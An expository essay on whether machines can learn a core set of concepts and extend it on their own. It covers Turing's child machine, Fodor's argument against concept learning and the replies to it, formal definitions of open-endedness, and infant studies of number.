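# Can a machine learn a core set of concepts and then extend it on its own?

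## The question and the terms it needs

Concept learning is the process by which a person, an animal or a machine gains a new general idea, such as number, animal or debt, and can then use it to sort things and reason about them. Psychologists study it in children, philosophers debate whether it is possible, and computer scientists have tried since about 1950 to make machines do it. Some of their work rests on the hope that a machine with a small stock of basic concepts could build new ones from them, and then keep going without people supplying each one.

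### Turing's child machine

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) gave an early and famous version of that hope. He wanted a machine that could pass for a person in conversation, and he estimated that sixty programmers, each working at his own rate of about a thousand digits a day, might need fifty years to write the program. He reasoned that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience, so programmers could instead write a child's mind and then teach it. He guessed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, which would make the child program fairly easy to write. But he also considered a child program that starts with a complete system of logical inference and a memory full of definitions.

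This plan depends on people throughout. The experimenter builds one child machine, teaches it, sees how well it learns and then tries another. The process resembles evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. Turing described learning itself as a search for behaviour that will "satisfy the teacher (or some other criterion)". The words in brackets matter because a machine that learns by itself needs a criterion other than satisfying a teacher.

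Turing also asked how a machine can learn if its rules of operation never change. Those rules must stay fixed because they describe completely how the machine will react, whatever its history. His answer was that learning changes lesser rules, which hold only for a time. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because it is a lasting text that sets out how ordinary laws are made and repealed. In a program, for example, the fixed rules might include an instruction to store any procedure that has worked and try it again later. The program could then gain a procedure for addition without any change to its fixed rules.

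This answer removes the paradox but leaves open how far such change can go. Turing framed that question by comparing a mind that receives an idea to an atomic pile that a neutron enters. In a pile below critical size, the disturbance from the neutron dies away, and in a larger pile it keeps growing. He thought most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea put into them produces on average less than one idea in reply, while a few are supercritical and can turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical but offered no argument that it could.

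The question has two parts. The first is whether a machine can learn a core set, meaning the small stock of concepts from which a learner builds the rest. The second is whether it can then extend that set on its own. The answer could be yes to one and no to the other, since a machine might learn a core set but fail to extend it, or extend one that its programmers supplied.

### What it takes to have a concept

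In the encyclopedia entry *Concepts*, Shea (2024) defines a concept as a mental representation that refers to something in the world and that a thinker can recombine with others in deliberate conscious thought. Requiring conscious thought would tie any question about machines to the separate and harder dispute over machine consciousness. A wider definition avoids that dispute by treating a concept as a reusable mental or computational unit that sorts cases, supports inference and combines with other units. Shea also distinguishes a concept from the information a thinker stores with it. This distinction matters for machines because a computer can store ten thousand sums as unrelated facts without having any unit for number that they share.

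Number is a convenient running example because it is easy to say what someone who has the concept should be able to do. First, a system that has the concept of seven should sort correctly. It should pick out seven apples, seven chairs and seven knocks at a door, and leave out groups of six. This evidence is easy to collect but also easy to misread. Seven apples usually cover more of a picture than six, so a system could score well by measuring area. In Shea's example from human hearing, English speakers hear /r/ and /l/ as two categories, but this does not require any representation of /r/ that they could use in deliberate thought.

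New combinations make a harder test. Many theorists accept the philosopher Gareth Evans's generality constraint, under which a person who has the concepts for "Anji loves Bryce" can also think that Bryce loves Anji, and can put any other individual she has a concept of in either place. By the same standard, a system that handles seven apples should handle seven of something it has never seen counted. Inference is a third kind of evidence. Given that there are seven and one more arrives, a system with the concept should conclude that there are eight. The fourth is reuse in later learning. A learner who has the concept of number should need fewer examples to learn addition than a learner who lacks it. Reuse bears most directly on whether a machine can extend its concepts on its own, because a concept that later learning never draws on does not help the machine extend them.

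A person can have a concept and still make mistakes about it. Shea recalls the philosophers' example of a person who falsely believes that arthritis can occur in muscles. On the leading theories, this is still a belief about arthritis, because facts outside the thinker help to determine what a concept refers to. A symbol's grounding is its connection, through perception, action or use, to what it stands for. For example, the numeral 3 has a perceptual grounding for a system that applies it to three cups on a table. Parab (2026) emphasises grounding by use in *Towards a universal language of concepts*, a survey that she wrote in 2022. For example, the symbol "plus" gets its meaning from what it does to the numbers on either side of it. Some researchers hold that concepts simply are simulations of perceiving and acting. Against the strong version of this view, Shea cites patients who have lost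 the motor abilities that go with a hammer but can still name one in a picture and say what it is for.

### Combining concepts and adding one

Parab's opening example is a cow with pink zebra stripes. Anyone who has the concepts of cow, pink and zebra can combine them to imagine this animal at once, without gaining a new concept. Adding a concept means keeping a combination, usually under a name, and building with it later without going back to its parts. Parab's example of a concept added this way is addition, which combines natural numbers, counting and the plus operation into a single concept that a person can then use as a unit.

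Researchers use the word "primitive" in two ways. In the strict sense, which Rule and Piantadosi (2025) adopt in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, a primitive concept is one that a mind does not define in terms of its other concepts. Their example is a model of word learning whose primitives include *cause*, *go* and *up*. A learner can use these to define "x lifts y" as "x causes y to go up", so *lift* is not a primitive. But Rule and Piantadosi point out that research on library learning often uses "primitive" for any term that has a name. In that usage, *lift* becomes a primitive as soon as the learner names it. Library learning means finding fragments that recur in solved problems, naming them and reusing them as building blocks. DreamCoder, a system that writes short programs to solve tasks, works this way. It is clearer to keep "primitive" for the strict sense and to call *lift*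 and *addition* reusable concepts.

Engineers choose what belongs in the core set, while psychologists look for evidence of what it contains. Parab describes a 2015 model of number knowledge by Rule and colleagues that starts with *number*, *successor*, *predecessor*, *more* and *less*, and learns how phrases such as "two hundred forty-two" fit together. Because the model starts with *number*, it can help explain how a learner masters a system of numerals, but it explains very little about how anyone acquires the idea of number. One hypothesis about human infants, core knowledge, is that they start with specialised systems for objects, agents, number and space. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (Johnston, 2023) reviews a research tradition that rejects such systems. Researchers in this tradition, whose programme Turing anticipated, follow the psychologist Jean Piaget and give an agent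 general methods of learning but little innate knowledge.

Both camps need to explain bootstrapping, which means using concepts the learner has already gained to reach ones it could not have reached directly before. Johnston reports principles from infant research that describe this well. Infants build higher schemas (Piaget's word for units of skill or knowledge) from lower ones, use those as parts of still higher ones, and fall back on the lower ones when the higher ones are not available. For example, a child who can count can learn to add, and repeated addition leads to multiplication.

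Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, propose two tests for telling a useful new concept from a mere label. Both use "primitive" in its wider sense. First, the new primitive's definition and all the solutions that use it must together be shorter than the old solutions. Second, the primitive must let a search of the same size solve some problems that it could not solve before.

An invented example illustrates both tests. Suppose a programming language can count but has no word for addition, so a program must spell out a 12-symbol counting loop each time it adds two numbers. Totaling two piles of coins takes one loop, or 12 symbols; three piles take 24 and four take 36. Defining "add" takes 12 symbols once, and each use then takes 2. For the two-pile problem alone, this raises the total from 12 symbols to 14, but for the three problems together it cuts the total from 72 to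 24. Suppose also that the search for solutions cannot find programs longer than 40 symbols. Without "add", the program for six piles needs 60 symbols, so the search would never find it. With "add" already in the library, the program needs only 10.

Cao and Yang assign infinite length to any problem that the search cannot solve. One such problem makes the old total infinite, and then any definition that makes the whole family solvable passes the first test, however long the definition is. The comparison is informative only for problems that the search could already solve, which is why the sum above excludes the six piles.

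In this example, "add" shortens programs and reduces search, but a patient enough programmer could have managed without it. Whether learning can ever do more than this is controversial, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that it cannot.

### Learning without a fixed end

A machine could gain one new concept, or fifty, and then stop. A process that doesn't stop is called "open-ended". *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines the term formally, using a system that produces a series of artifacts (designs, proofs, strategies or, here, concepts) and an observer who tries to predict the next ones. The system is open-ended if the series is both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error about artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. The series is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still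 later T′ with a larger expected error, ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). It is learnable if seeing more artifacts always reduces the expected error, so that the expected ℓ(t′, T) is smaller than the expected ℓ(t, T) whenever t′ lies between t and T.

Novelty and learnability each rule out cases that the other allows. A television showing random noise is learnable at first, but it offers nothing new to learn once the observer has worked out the distribution of the noise. If someone keeps switching to channels with arbitrary new distributions, the output is novel again but no longer learnable, because the earlier channels carry no information about the next one. A program that prints the whole numbers in order fails the novelty condition, because an observer who understands that each number is one more than the last can predict every later line.

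Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer and the time span. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A student of aerospace engineering would find the designs both new and learnable, but a mouse could learn nothing from them, and an alien with vast knowledge of the field may find nothing new in them. To illustrate the role of time, they cite AdA, an agent that learned in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, so they class it as open-ended over roughly a month. They also allow a system to act as its own observer, which matters for any claim that a machine extends its concepts by itself.

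Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that novelty and learnability are not enough, because a system could keep producing new and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. Their own definition uses the least information about an environment that an agent needs to reach a given level of expected reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can earn rewards for which this quantity keeps growing in proportion to time. They work this out for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks an option and receives a reward. With eight options, an agent never needs more than three bits to identify the best one, so no such environment is open-ended. Their objection also applies to concepts like number, though these are very different from bandit problems. A machine might keep defining new classes of integers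 that surprise and even instruct an observer but don't help the machine solve anything, so the formal definition has to be supplemented with evidence of reuse.

### What "on its own" means

No learner starts from nothing or works without any help. A child who learns to count gets the number words from other people, along with a good deal of correction. To say that a machine extends its concepts on its own is therefore vague until one specifies which parts of the work people did. Four questions cover most of it, for any system:

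1. Who supplied the starting concepts?
2. Who chose the tasks and their order?
3. Who supplied the verifier, that is, whatever decides that a solution or a new concept is good?
4. Who decided which new concepts to keep?

The second question is easy to overlook. Cao and Yang imagine a model that has never seen any mathematics and ask whether it would form the concept of number from scenes of five apples, seven chairs and three people. Whoever picks the scenes can make the concept much easier to find, for example by showing a run of pictures that share a count and almost nothing else. The order of the examples can also help. The choice and order of what a system learns from is usually called its curriculum.

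A verifier may be a test, a proof checker, an experiment or a person. Checking the answer to a sum is simple, but judging the concept of negative numbers is much harder because most of its value lies in algebra that nobody can do without it. The fourth question is therefore separate from the third, since a system can check its answers perfectly and still have no good way to tell which of its inventions are worth keeping in memory. Cao and Yang rank systems on a related scale, by whether they search a fixed space or can change it, how far they create their own vocabulary, and how far they control their own verifier. They put DreamCoder in the middle because it adds entries to its own library, but people supply its family of tasks and its standard of success.

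In Turing's plan, programmers write the child machine and a teacher sets its lessons. The teacher, "or some other criterion", judges the results. Turing thought the machine might arrive at some of its working rules itself, by scientific induction, but the experimenter would still decide which child machines were worth teaching further.

The alternative to building a machine that learns its concepts is whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into a computer model detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour and its learning. The copy would include the concepts the brain already has and whatever enables people to gain more. Turing proposed writing a program for a child's mind because one for an adult's would be too long to write, but emulation would produce an adult mind without anyone writing it. The four questions still apply. The starting concepts would come from the person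 whose brain was copied, and so at first would the habits of judgement about what is worth remembering. The copy's later tasks would depend on the people who ran it and on how much freedom they gave it.

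## Whether learning can add a new concept: the logical argument

Between 1975 and 2008, Jerry Fodor published several versions of an argument that learning cannot give anyone a new concept. He was writing about people, but most of the argument applies to machines too. If he was right, a machine's core set of concepts determines from the start everything it could ever think, and learning a concept such as *addition* only makes some of those thoughts shorter to write.

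### Fodor's argument from 1975 to 2008

In his book *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor proposed that people think in an internal language, which has basic symbols and rules for combining them. A common kind of laboratory experiment shows what learning would be like in such a language. People see objects that differ in shape, colour and size, and have to work out which ones are "daxes". Suppose a dax is anything small or red. Someone who already has *small*, *red*, *circle* and so on can combine them with "and", "or" and "not" into possible rules, and drop the rules that the examples contradict. As Rule and Piantadosi reconstruct it, the argument then goes roughly like this:

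1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about what it applies to and testing them.
2. A learner can state a hypothesis only in concepts that the learner already has.
3. If the new concept is a combination of those concepts, the learner could express it before learning it.
4. If the new concept is a primitive, no combination of the old concepts expresses it, so the learner cannot form the hypothesis and never gets to test it.
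5. Learning therefore cannot increase expressive power, the range of thoughts that the internal language can state at all.

They compare this to a programming language. No Python program can make Python able to express something it could not express before.

Bayesian statistics gives the same result. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability P(h) for each hypothesis h, and after seeing data d changes it to P(h|d) = P(d|h)P(h)/P(d). Leaving out a hypothesis that the learner cannot state amounts to giving it a starting probability of zero. Because the update multiplies by P(h), that probability stays at zero whatever the data. Evidence can only shift probability among the hypotheses the learner started with. Fodor called this "belief fixation" and denied that it was concept learning.

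By 1981 Fodor was willing to count some combinations of simpler concepts as learned. A mind might test candidate combinations in a separate compartment and release one to memory and reasoning only after it had passed. But he thought very few everyday concepts are combinations. Philosophers and linguists had tried to define ordinary words in simpler terms, and he judged that they had failed except with technical terms such as "prime number". Prototypes, or typical examples, could not replace definitions either, because people don't arrive at the typical brown cow by combining a typical brown thing with a typical cow. On this argument, nearly every single-word concept, even *carburettor*, had to be an unlearned primitive that experience triggers without supplying evidence for it. Fodor wrote of the argument, "I am not convinced myself." The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that evolution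 could not have prepared people for every future culture and technology, which makes the conclusion hard to believe but doesn't show where the argument goes wrong.

The last version of the argument does not depend on whether concepts have parts. Fodor presented it at a 2005 symposium, transcribed in *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (Niyogi and Snedeker, 2005), and again in his 2008 book *LOT 2*. At the symposium, he argued that to learn that the concept *bachelor* is the concept *unmarried man*, a learner has to consider that hypothesis, which requires thinking about being an unmarried man. Anyone who can think about that already has the concept. In the book, he made the same point about *green or triangular*. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, quote his conclusion that "the whole notion of concept learning is per se confused".

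Fodor did not infer that all concepts are innate, because he thought people could acquire them in ways other than learning. In 2008 he sketched a process in which the learner first forms a stereotype from examples, by ordinary induction, and then the brain locks onto the property behind the stereotype without any reasoning. For an engineer, it hardly matters whether Fodor would have called this process learning, as long as the program ends up with a new concept it can use. The 1975 conclusion is harder to dismiss, because it implies a limit on what the program can ever express with its own resources.

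### Does the argument apply to neural networks?

Rule and Piantadosi think the argument about an internal language also applies to neural networks, even though they contain no sentences. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable number called a weight. The designer's choice of structure determines which weights there are and what values they can take, and each complete setting of the weights is one hypothesis about how to get from inputs to outputs. A toy network with two weights, each with 256 possible values, has 65,536 possible settings, and training picks one of them without adding any.

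The 1975 conclusion therefore carries over, but Fodor's 2008 charge of circularity is harder to apply to a network. The charge applies to a learner who must entertain the thought "daxes are the green or triangular things" before accepting it. Training usually shifts each weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error, so the network can approach a concept without first representing the finished version. The fixed range is also a weak limit in practice. A network with a billion weights can tell cats from dogs at some settings, but vastly more settings do nothing useful, and knowing that all of them were available at the start doesn't help anyone find the good ones.

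Clatterbuck and Gentry, in *Learning incommensurate concepts*, show how to restate Fodor's argument against another kind of learner that doesn't use sentences. One such learner places colours in a space where similar colours lie close together, and it can only form concepts that are convex regions, which include every point between any two of their members. It can learn *yellow* from a few examples, without a definition. But it can never form a concept whose members are scattered across the space, so the geometry limits what it can learn, just as vocabulary limits a learner that uses sentences. Clatterbuck and Gentry's solution is to let learning reshape the space, so that things that were far apart become neighbours. Neural networks do something similar in the layers between input and output, although the network's structure still limits how much they can reshape the space.

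### Learning without testing a hypothesis

Margolis and Laurence dispute the charge of circularity with the example of a dancer who has missed a class. She watches the others perform Maxwell's Rant, a Scottish country dance, and tries to represent its eight moves in order. Each time she watches, she corrects some mistakes. Finally, she notices that she has left out the move just before the final turn. She now knows what the sequence must be, although she has not yet put it all together in her mind. When she does, she gains a new complex concept, and all her evidence for it came before she formed it. Margolis and Laurence argue that even if she then watched once more to make sure, the learning would not be circular, because learning can include both forming a concept and checking it.

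They also describe learning that involves no hypothesis. A person who has only ever seen white swans sees a black one and gains the concept *black swan*. A student hears a definition in a logic lecture and gains *valid argument*. A simple mechanism might form a concept for any pair of features that it finds nearly always occur together. Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, adds the Garcia effect, in which an animal that feels sick after eating an unfamiliar food later avoids that food.

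Margolis and Laurence find two replies that Fodor could make weak. The first is that these are not cases of learning. Fodor contrasted learning with gaining a concept through surgery or a bang on the head, where the concept would fit the person's situation only by luck, but perception and language reliably give people concepts that fit. The second is that these cases involve hidden hypothesis tests, but people can memorise a phone number without first guessing it and then looking for evidence. Sterelny, in *Fodor's nativism*, takes a similar middle position. He agrees with Fodor that people do not get most concepts by confirming definitions, but denies that experience just switches on something already there.

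These examples defeat the 2008 argument, at least for complex concepts, but they do not affect the 1975 one. *Black swan*, *valid argument* and the eight-move dance all combine things the learner could already express. A program that learns to form "F and G" could already state "F and G" before it did so.

An answer to the 1975 argument must show how a learner could gain a primitive. In *Radical Concept Nativism*, Laurence and Margolis object that earlier critics left this unexplained. Their own proposal, as Rule and Piantadosi describe it, borrows Fodor's theory of reference, on which the concept *dog* refers to dogs because their presence causes people to use it. Gaining the concept then means gaining that causal link. Suppose a child tends to sort things by shape and to assume that animals of one kind share a hidden nature. When the child first meets a dog, the unfamiliar shape prompts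 a new mental symbol, and with experience dogs come to activate it reliably, so the child never needs a hypothesis that already contains *dog*. Laurence and Margolis offer this as a sketch and consider the problem still open.

Carey argues that gaining a primitive in some such way would increase expressive power even in Fodor's sense, because what a language can state depends on its basic vocabulary as well as on words like "and" and "not". If no combination of a learner's concepts amounts to *dog*, then a learner who gains it can think thoughts that were impossible before. (The mechanism for which Carey is best known, a kind of bootstrapping, has drawn its own charge of circularity.)

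The philosopher Georges Rey replied to Carey by distinguishing the concepts a person possesses from the ones that are manifest. In his usage, a concept is manifest if the person can use it now, and possessed if some course of development could make it manifest. Learning can then change which concepts are manifest, but it never adds to the ones people possess. Carey points out that on this definition everyone is born possessing every concept they will ever use, and that even the strongest opponent of innate ideas would agree. Her reply applies equally to machines, since in Rey's sense a new computer already possesses every program that anyone will ever run on it.

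### Concepts built from parts that are not concepts

Fodor's 1981 argument relied on the fact that attempts to define most concepts in terms of other concepts had failed. But a concept could have parts that are not themselves concepts. *Are most of our concepts innate?* makes this reply in general terms, arguing that a concept may be primitive at the level of meanings and still be partly acquired, if a person acquires some of the lower-level conditions that produce it.

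Rule and Piantadosi compare concepts to computer files. A text file that contains "Hello, World!" consists of bits, though not of smaller files. Similarly, *dachshund* might have no definition in terms of other concepts and still consist of simpler computations. They argue that it must have some internal structure, because otherwise the mind could not tell it apart from its other concepts. To show how simple the parts could be, they describe Rule 110, a row of black and white squares. Eight fixed rules determine each square's next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. With the right starting pattern, the row can carry out any computation, so if *dachshund* is a computation, some pattern of black and white squares expresses it.

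A follower of Fodor could answer that the learner must still be able to represent the possible patterns, so the range of possible concepts remains the same. Rule and Piantadosi accept that the range is the same, but they deny that the learner starts with the concepts themselves. This invalidates Fodor's inference that if nobody can define a concept, nobody learned it, but it doesn't show how anyone does learn it. We can describe a painting as a grid of coloured dots even if the artist didn't paint it dot by dot. Likewise, a learner could arrive at *dachshund* without assembling it from the simplest computations available.

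### Meaning by inferential role

A concept's inferential role is the set of inferences it takes part in. If this role gives the concept its meaning, a learner can introduce a new symbol and give it meaning by learning how to reason with it. Clatterbuck and Gentry take an example from the philosopher Ned Block, who recalled meeting "energy", "momentum", "acceleration" and "mass" all at once in his first physics course. He learned how they relate to one another and how to calculate with them correctly, without anyone defining them in words he already knew. For instance, a student who has little idea of what mass is can still tell from F = ma that if the force stays the same and the mass goes up, the acceleration must go down.

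At the 2005 symposium, the psychologist Alison Gopnik proposed a more exact version, which uses causal Bayes nets. In these diagrams, each node stands for a variable, arrows run from causes to effects, and probabilities measure how strongly the effects depend on the causes. She suggested treating nodes as concepts. Programs that learn such diagrams can add a node for an unobserved variable if the observed variables alone cannot explain the data. Suppose two lamps in different rooms always flicker at the same moment, and switching off either one does not affect the other. A program could infer a hidden common cause, and so gain a variable for the supply voltage without being told about voltage.

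Fodor objected that the shape of a diagram doesn't determine what the diagram is about. The same diagram could describe rhinoceroses that are afraid of mice or trains that run over people. Jesse Snedeker, who chaired the discussion, asked how concepts that differ only in their links to each other could connect with the world at all. Gopnik answered that the earliest concepts also draw on perceptual information, for example about space. That is a good answer for any machine with sensors, because two diagrams of the same shape are no longer interchangeable once some of the nodes in one of them respond to trains. But the machine has to get those first nodes from somewhere, so it still needs a core set.

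A defender of Fodor could also say that the voltage node only means "whatever makes both lamps flicker", which the program could already express. Rule and Piantadosi report an answer from the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf. "The thing I had for lunch" may refer to a sandwich today and a pizza tomorrow, but someone with a separate symbol for sandwiches can keep thinking about them whatever is for lunch. Similarly, a program with a separate symbol for its hidden variable can test whether that variable also affects the heater, or whether it ever changes while the lamps are off.

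Fodor's other objection was that causal roles don't combine the way concepts do. Knowing the causal roles of cows and of brown things is not enough to predict the causal role of brown cows. Rule and Piantadosi reply that computations do combine, because one can act on the inner workings of another. For example, the operation "apply this function twice" turns x² into x⁴ and x − 1 into x − 2. The results differ because the functions differ inside, and anyone who knows the operation and the function can work out the result. This shows that procedures can combine in the way Fodor required, but not that human concepts are procedures of this kind.

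### Machines with no expressive power left to gain

In 1936 Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a finite list of rules. He meant it as a model of a person calculating with pencil and paper. Some of these machines are universal, which means they can imitate any of the others when given the right instructions on the tape. Under the Church-Turing thesis, which computer scientists widely accept although it has no formal proof, a universal machine can carry out every procedure that a person could carry out step by step. A system with this ability is called "Turing-universal", and it can be very simple. Rule 110 is Turing-universal with only two colours of square, and some universal Turing machines have fewer than two dozen rules.

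Rule and Piantadosi point out that a Turing-universal system can already express every computation, so if concepts are computations, no added primitive could extend its range. They argue that human minds are universal too, partly because people can learn to operate universal systems and reason about them. The case is simpler for computers, since every general-purpose programming language is universal if one ignores memory limits. A machine's core set could therefore be tiny without restricting what the machine can compute, though a larger set would make some programs shorter.

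Rule and Piantadosi say that this refutes none of Fodor's premises. They agree that learning cannot increase the expressive power of such a system, and reject only his assumption that gaining a concept would have to increase it. But universality only covers computation. If *dog* is about dogs partly because dogs cause its use, then a universal computer cut off from the world could run every possible procedure on a dog symbol without linking the symbol to dogs. Carey's claim that a new primitive adds something therefore still stands for concepts of things in the world, but it is much harder to defend for mathematical concepts such as *addition*.

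The conclusion changes when time and memory are limited. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at once, so it can't express a concept that takes six primitives. But if it forms two chunks of three primitives each and names them, it can express the concept with two symbols. By repeating this process, it can build longer and longer expressions. Fodor granted much the same point in 1975, when he discussed the benefits of learning a natural language, but he thought practical limits had no theoretical interest. Rule and Piantadosi consider this his mistake, because he reasoned about minds with unlimited resources and limited primitives, while people have limited resources and unlimited primitives.

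However, the gain is limited to strings that contain the named chunks. Ten primitives can form 1,000,000 strings of six, and fewer than 8,000 of those contain either of two given three-primitive chunks. Naming those two chunks therefore brings less than 1% of the strings within reach, so a limited mind needs to name the right chunks.

### Possessing a concept by degrees

Fodor assumed that at any moment a mind either has a concept or lacks it, but some of his critics dispute this. Rule and Piantadosi cite the philosopher Michael Deigan, who notes that many learning programs generate hypotheses at random. Such a program might find the right rule once and then not find it again for a very long time, so Deigan argues that the program cannot properly represent the rule until it has stored it under a label.

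Rule and Piantadosi go further and define possession as a quantity. Let T(c) be the total number of bits needed to specify a concept c, for example the length of the shortest program that produces it. Let R(c) be the number of bits a learner must get from outside to select c. The degree to which the learner possesses c is then T(c) − R(c), the number of bits the learner supplies.

They explain the measure with word processors and the text of J. R. R. Tolkien's novel *The Hobbit*, which contains roughly 587,000 bits of information. Every word processor has a keyboard, so it can produce any text. Some also have buttons that insert parts of the novel, which the user must press in the right order. With one button for each of the 19 chapters, there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ possible orders, and choosing the right one takes about 57 bits.

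| What the program has | Bits the user must supply | Share of the text it possesses |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard only | About 587,000 | Close to 0% |
| A button for each of 4,850 sentences | About 52,400 | 91% |
| A button for each of 19 chapters | About 57 | 99.99% |
| One button for the whole book | Almost none | Almost 100% |

Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316 bits and 94% for the sentence buttons, but they used a natural logarithm to calculate that figure. The table uses base 2, as they do for the chapters.

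The measure gives sensible results for some other cases. Young indigo buntings, which migrate, need only a few views of the night sky to learn where north is, so on this measure they already possess most of what they need. A learner that starts from minimal universal primitives possesses almost nothing of *carburettor*. Possession can be negative if a learner's existing habits make a concept harder to reach than its length would suggest. Rule and Piantadosi think this may be true of relativity for people used to Newton's view of time and space.

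It also makes Fodor's belief fixation a form of concept acquisition. A Bayesian learner needs log₂(1/p) bits to pick out a hypothesis with probability p. If evidence raises that probability from 1/1,024 to 1/4, the learner needs 2 bits instead of 10, and so possesses the concept more fully than before.

Fodor would probably have said that this changes the subject, and he would have had a point. He asked whether a learner can have a thought at all, while T(c) − R(c) measures how much outside help the learner needs to reach it. A doctor needs less evidence to think of flu in January than in July, so on this measure she possesses the concept of flu more fully in winter. Most people would say that she has the same concept all year and that it comes to mind more easily then. Rule and Piantadosi therefore answer the 1981 argument, accept the 1975 conclusion for universal systems while denying that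 it matters, and answer the 2008 argument by redefining what it means to possess a concept. Still, their question is more useful to ask about a machine, because a machine cannot use a concept that its search would never find, even if it could express that concept in principle.

### What a named chunk saves and what it costs

Suppose a machine has 10 primitives and is searching for one particular string of six. There are 10⁶, or 1,000,000, strings to try. If the target consists of two three-symbol chunks, and the machine can find each chunk separately, it has only 10³, or 1,000, strings to try for each. Naming both chunks gives it 12 symbols, and the target is then one of 12², or 144, two-symbol strings. The whole search takes at most 1,000 + 1,000 + 144 = 2,144 tries, about 1/470 as many. In Rule and Piantadosi's terms, naming the chunks reduces the information needed to select the target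 from about 19.9 bits to about 7.2.

The saving depends on something that rewards the chunks. If the machine only learns whether a complete six-symbol string is right, it cannot recognise a correct half, so it has to try each of the 1,000 possible first halves with each of the 1,000 possible second halves, which is 1,000,000 tries again. Smaller tasks that a single chunk solves would fix this, as would a score that rises when half the string is correct, but someone or something has to provide those tasks or that score.

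New names also make every other search longer. With 12 symbols instead of 10, a six-symbol target that contains neither chunk is one of 12⁶ strings, almost 3,000,000, rather than one of 10⁶. If the machine adds 90 useless names to its original 10 symbols, a search for a three-symbol string grows from 1,000 possibilities to 1,000,000. A machine that kept every combination it came across would soon do worse than one that never learned anything.

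Cao and Yang's two conditions for a useful new primitive help to separate good names from bad ones. As the example of "add" showed, the definition has to save more symbols across a family of tasks than it adds, and the new primitive has to bring some tasks within the search budget. Call the two chunks A and B. Their definitions take six symbols in total, so naming them increases the total from six symbols to eight if AB is the only target, but reduces it from 24 to 14 if the targets are all four pairs, AA, AB, BA and BB.

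For the second condition, suppose the machine is allowed 10,000 tries and starts with the shortest strings. Without the names, it uses up its tries on strings of four symbols or fewer and never reaches a target. With them, it covers every string of one or two symbols in 156 tries. The 90 useless names fail both conditions, because each one needs a definition but shortens nothing and doesn't help the machine solve any new task within the limit. But a name that is useless for one family of tasks may be valuable for another, so whoever chooses the family largely decides which concepts pass.

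Logic and arithmetic can show that a machine with limited resources could come to express things it could not express before, and how much searching and storage this would take, but not that any machine does it. The calculation depends on the assumption that something rewards the right three-symbol strings. Experiments are needed to find out whether anything does so for a particular machine without people arranging it.

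## How people start with few concepts and gain more

People are the one clear case of a learner that starts with a few concepts and gains thousands more. Psychologists have studied this process most closely for number, partly because a researcher can test a two-year-old's understanding of "three" by asking for three pennies and counting how many the child hands over.

### What infants start with

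Under the core knowledge hypothesis, infants start with specialised systems, such as those for objects and agents, that last into adulthood. According to *Cross-linguistic regularities and learner biases reflect “core” mechanics*, these systems continue to shape how adults see and use language.

Since infants can't answer questions, researchers measure how long infants look at events. An infant who sees the same kind of event repeatedly gets bored and looks away sooner. If the infant then looks longer at one new event than at another, researchers infer that the infant found it more different or more surprising.

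*Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* reports an experiment in which 24 infants watched an agent move repeatedly along the same path to the same goal. Their average looking time fell from 13.8 seconds to 9.4. The experimenters then changed either the goal or the path. The infants looked for 9.6 seconds on average when the agent took the old path to a new goal, and for 7.3 seconds when it took a new path to the old goal. Nineteen of the 24 looked longer at the new goal. Infants who had noticed only the movement should have looked longer at the new path, so this result suggests that they saw the action as aimed at a goal. But the experimenters also recorded where the infants looked in anticipation, and this measure did not agree with the looking times, so it is less clear what the infants understood.

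*Measuring inhibitory control in children and adults* recounts the best-known experiment on small numbers, in which the psychologist Karen Wynn used Mickey Mouse figures to show simple sums to infants of four and five months. The infants looked longer when adding one figure to another appeared to give one or three figures than when it gave two. Wynn concluded that infants can work out the exact result of a simple sum. A more modest explanation is that the infants keep one mental symbol for each hidden object and notice when the symbols and the objects don't match.

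*Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts* (Carey, 2004) describes evidence that infants have a system for keeping track of a few objects. Infants of 10 to 14 months watched an experimenter put objects into a box that they could reach into but not see into. After three objects went in, they kept reaching until they had taken out all three. After four went in, they often stopped after taking out only one or two. So they failed to distinguish four from one, although they could distinguish three from two, which is a smaller ratio. The limit seems to be the number of objects an infant can keep track of at once.

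Infants also have a sense of approximate number. Fei Xu and Elizabeth Spelke showed infants of six to seven months one array of dots after another, controlling for the total area and density of the dots. Infants who had grown bored with arrays of 8 dots looked longer at arrays of 16. They could also tell 16 from 32, but not 8 from 12 or 16 from 24. Whether infants can tell two numbers apart depends on the ratio between them, which has to be greater than 3 to 2 at this age. Neither system provides a concept of seven, because one stops at three and the other is too imprecise to distinguish seven from eight.

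Researchers disagree about how many concepts are innate. Carey thinks infants are born with concepts such as *object*, *agent*, *goal* and *cause*, though even a four-month-old has had time to learn. *Kick-starting concept formation with intrinsically motivated learning* starts instead from Piaget's description of a baby with a rattle. The baby makes a noise by accident, repeats the movement until it can shake the rattle on purpose, and so learns that a rattle is something to grasp, shake and make noise with. In the glossary *What we mean when we say semantic*, one contributor formally dissented from the entry for "concept" because it seemed to assume that people learn most concepts through the senses.

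Some findings from infant looking are also weaker than others. *Do infants use cues of saliva-sharing to infer close relationships?* repeated an earlier study and found that 29 of 50 infants looked first at the actress who had shared saliva, as the hypothesis predicted. If each infant had looked at random, 29 or more would have looked at her first about one time in six. The study is about social relationships, so it doesn't count against the work on number, but it is a reason to want replications before adding a concept to the core set based on any one looking-time result.

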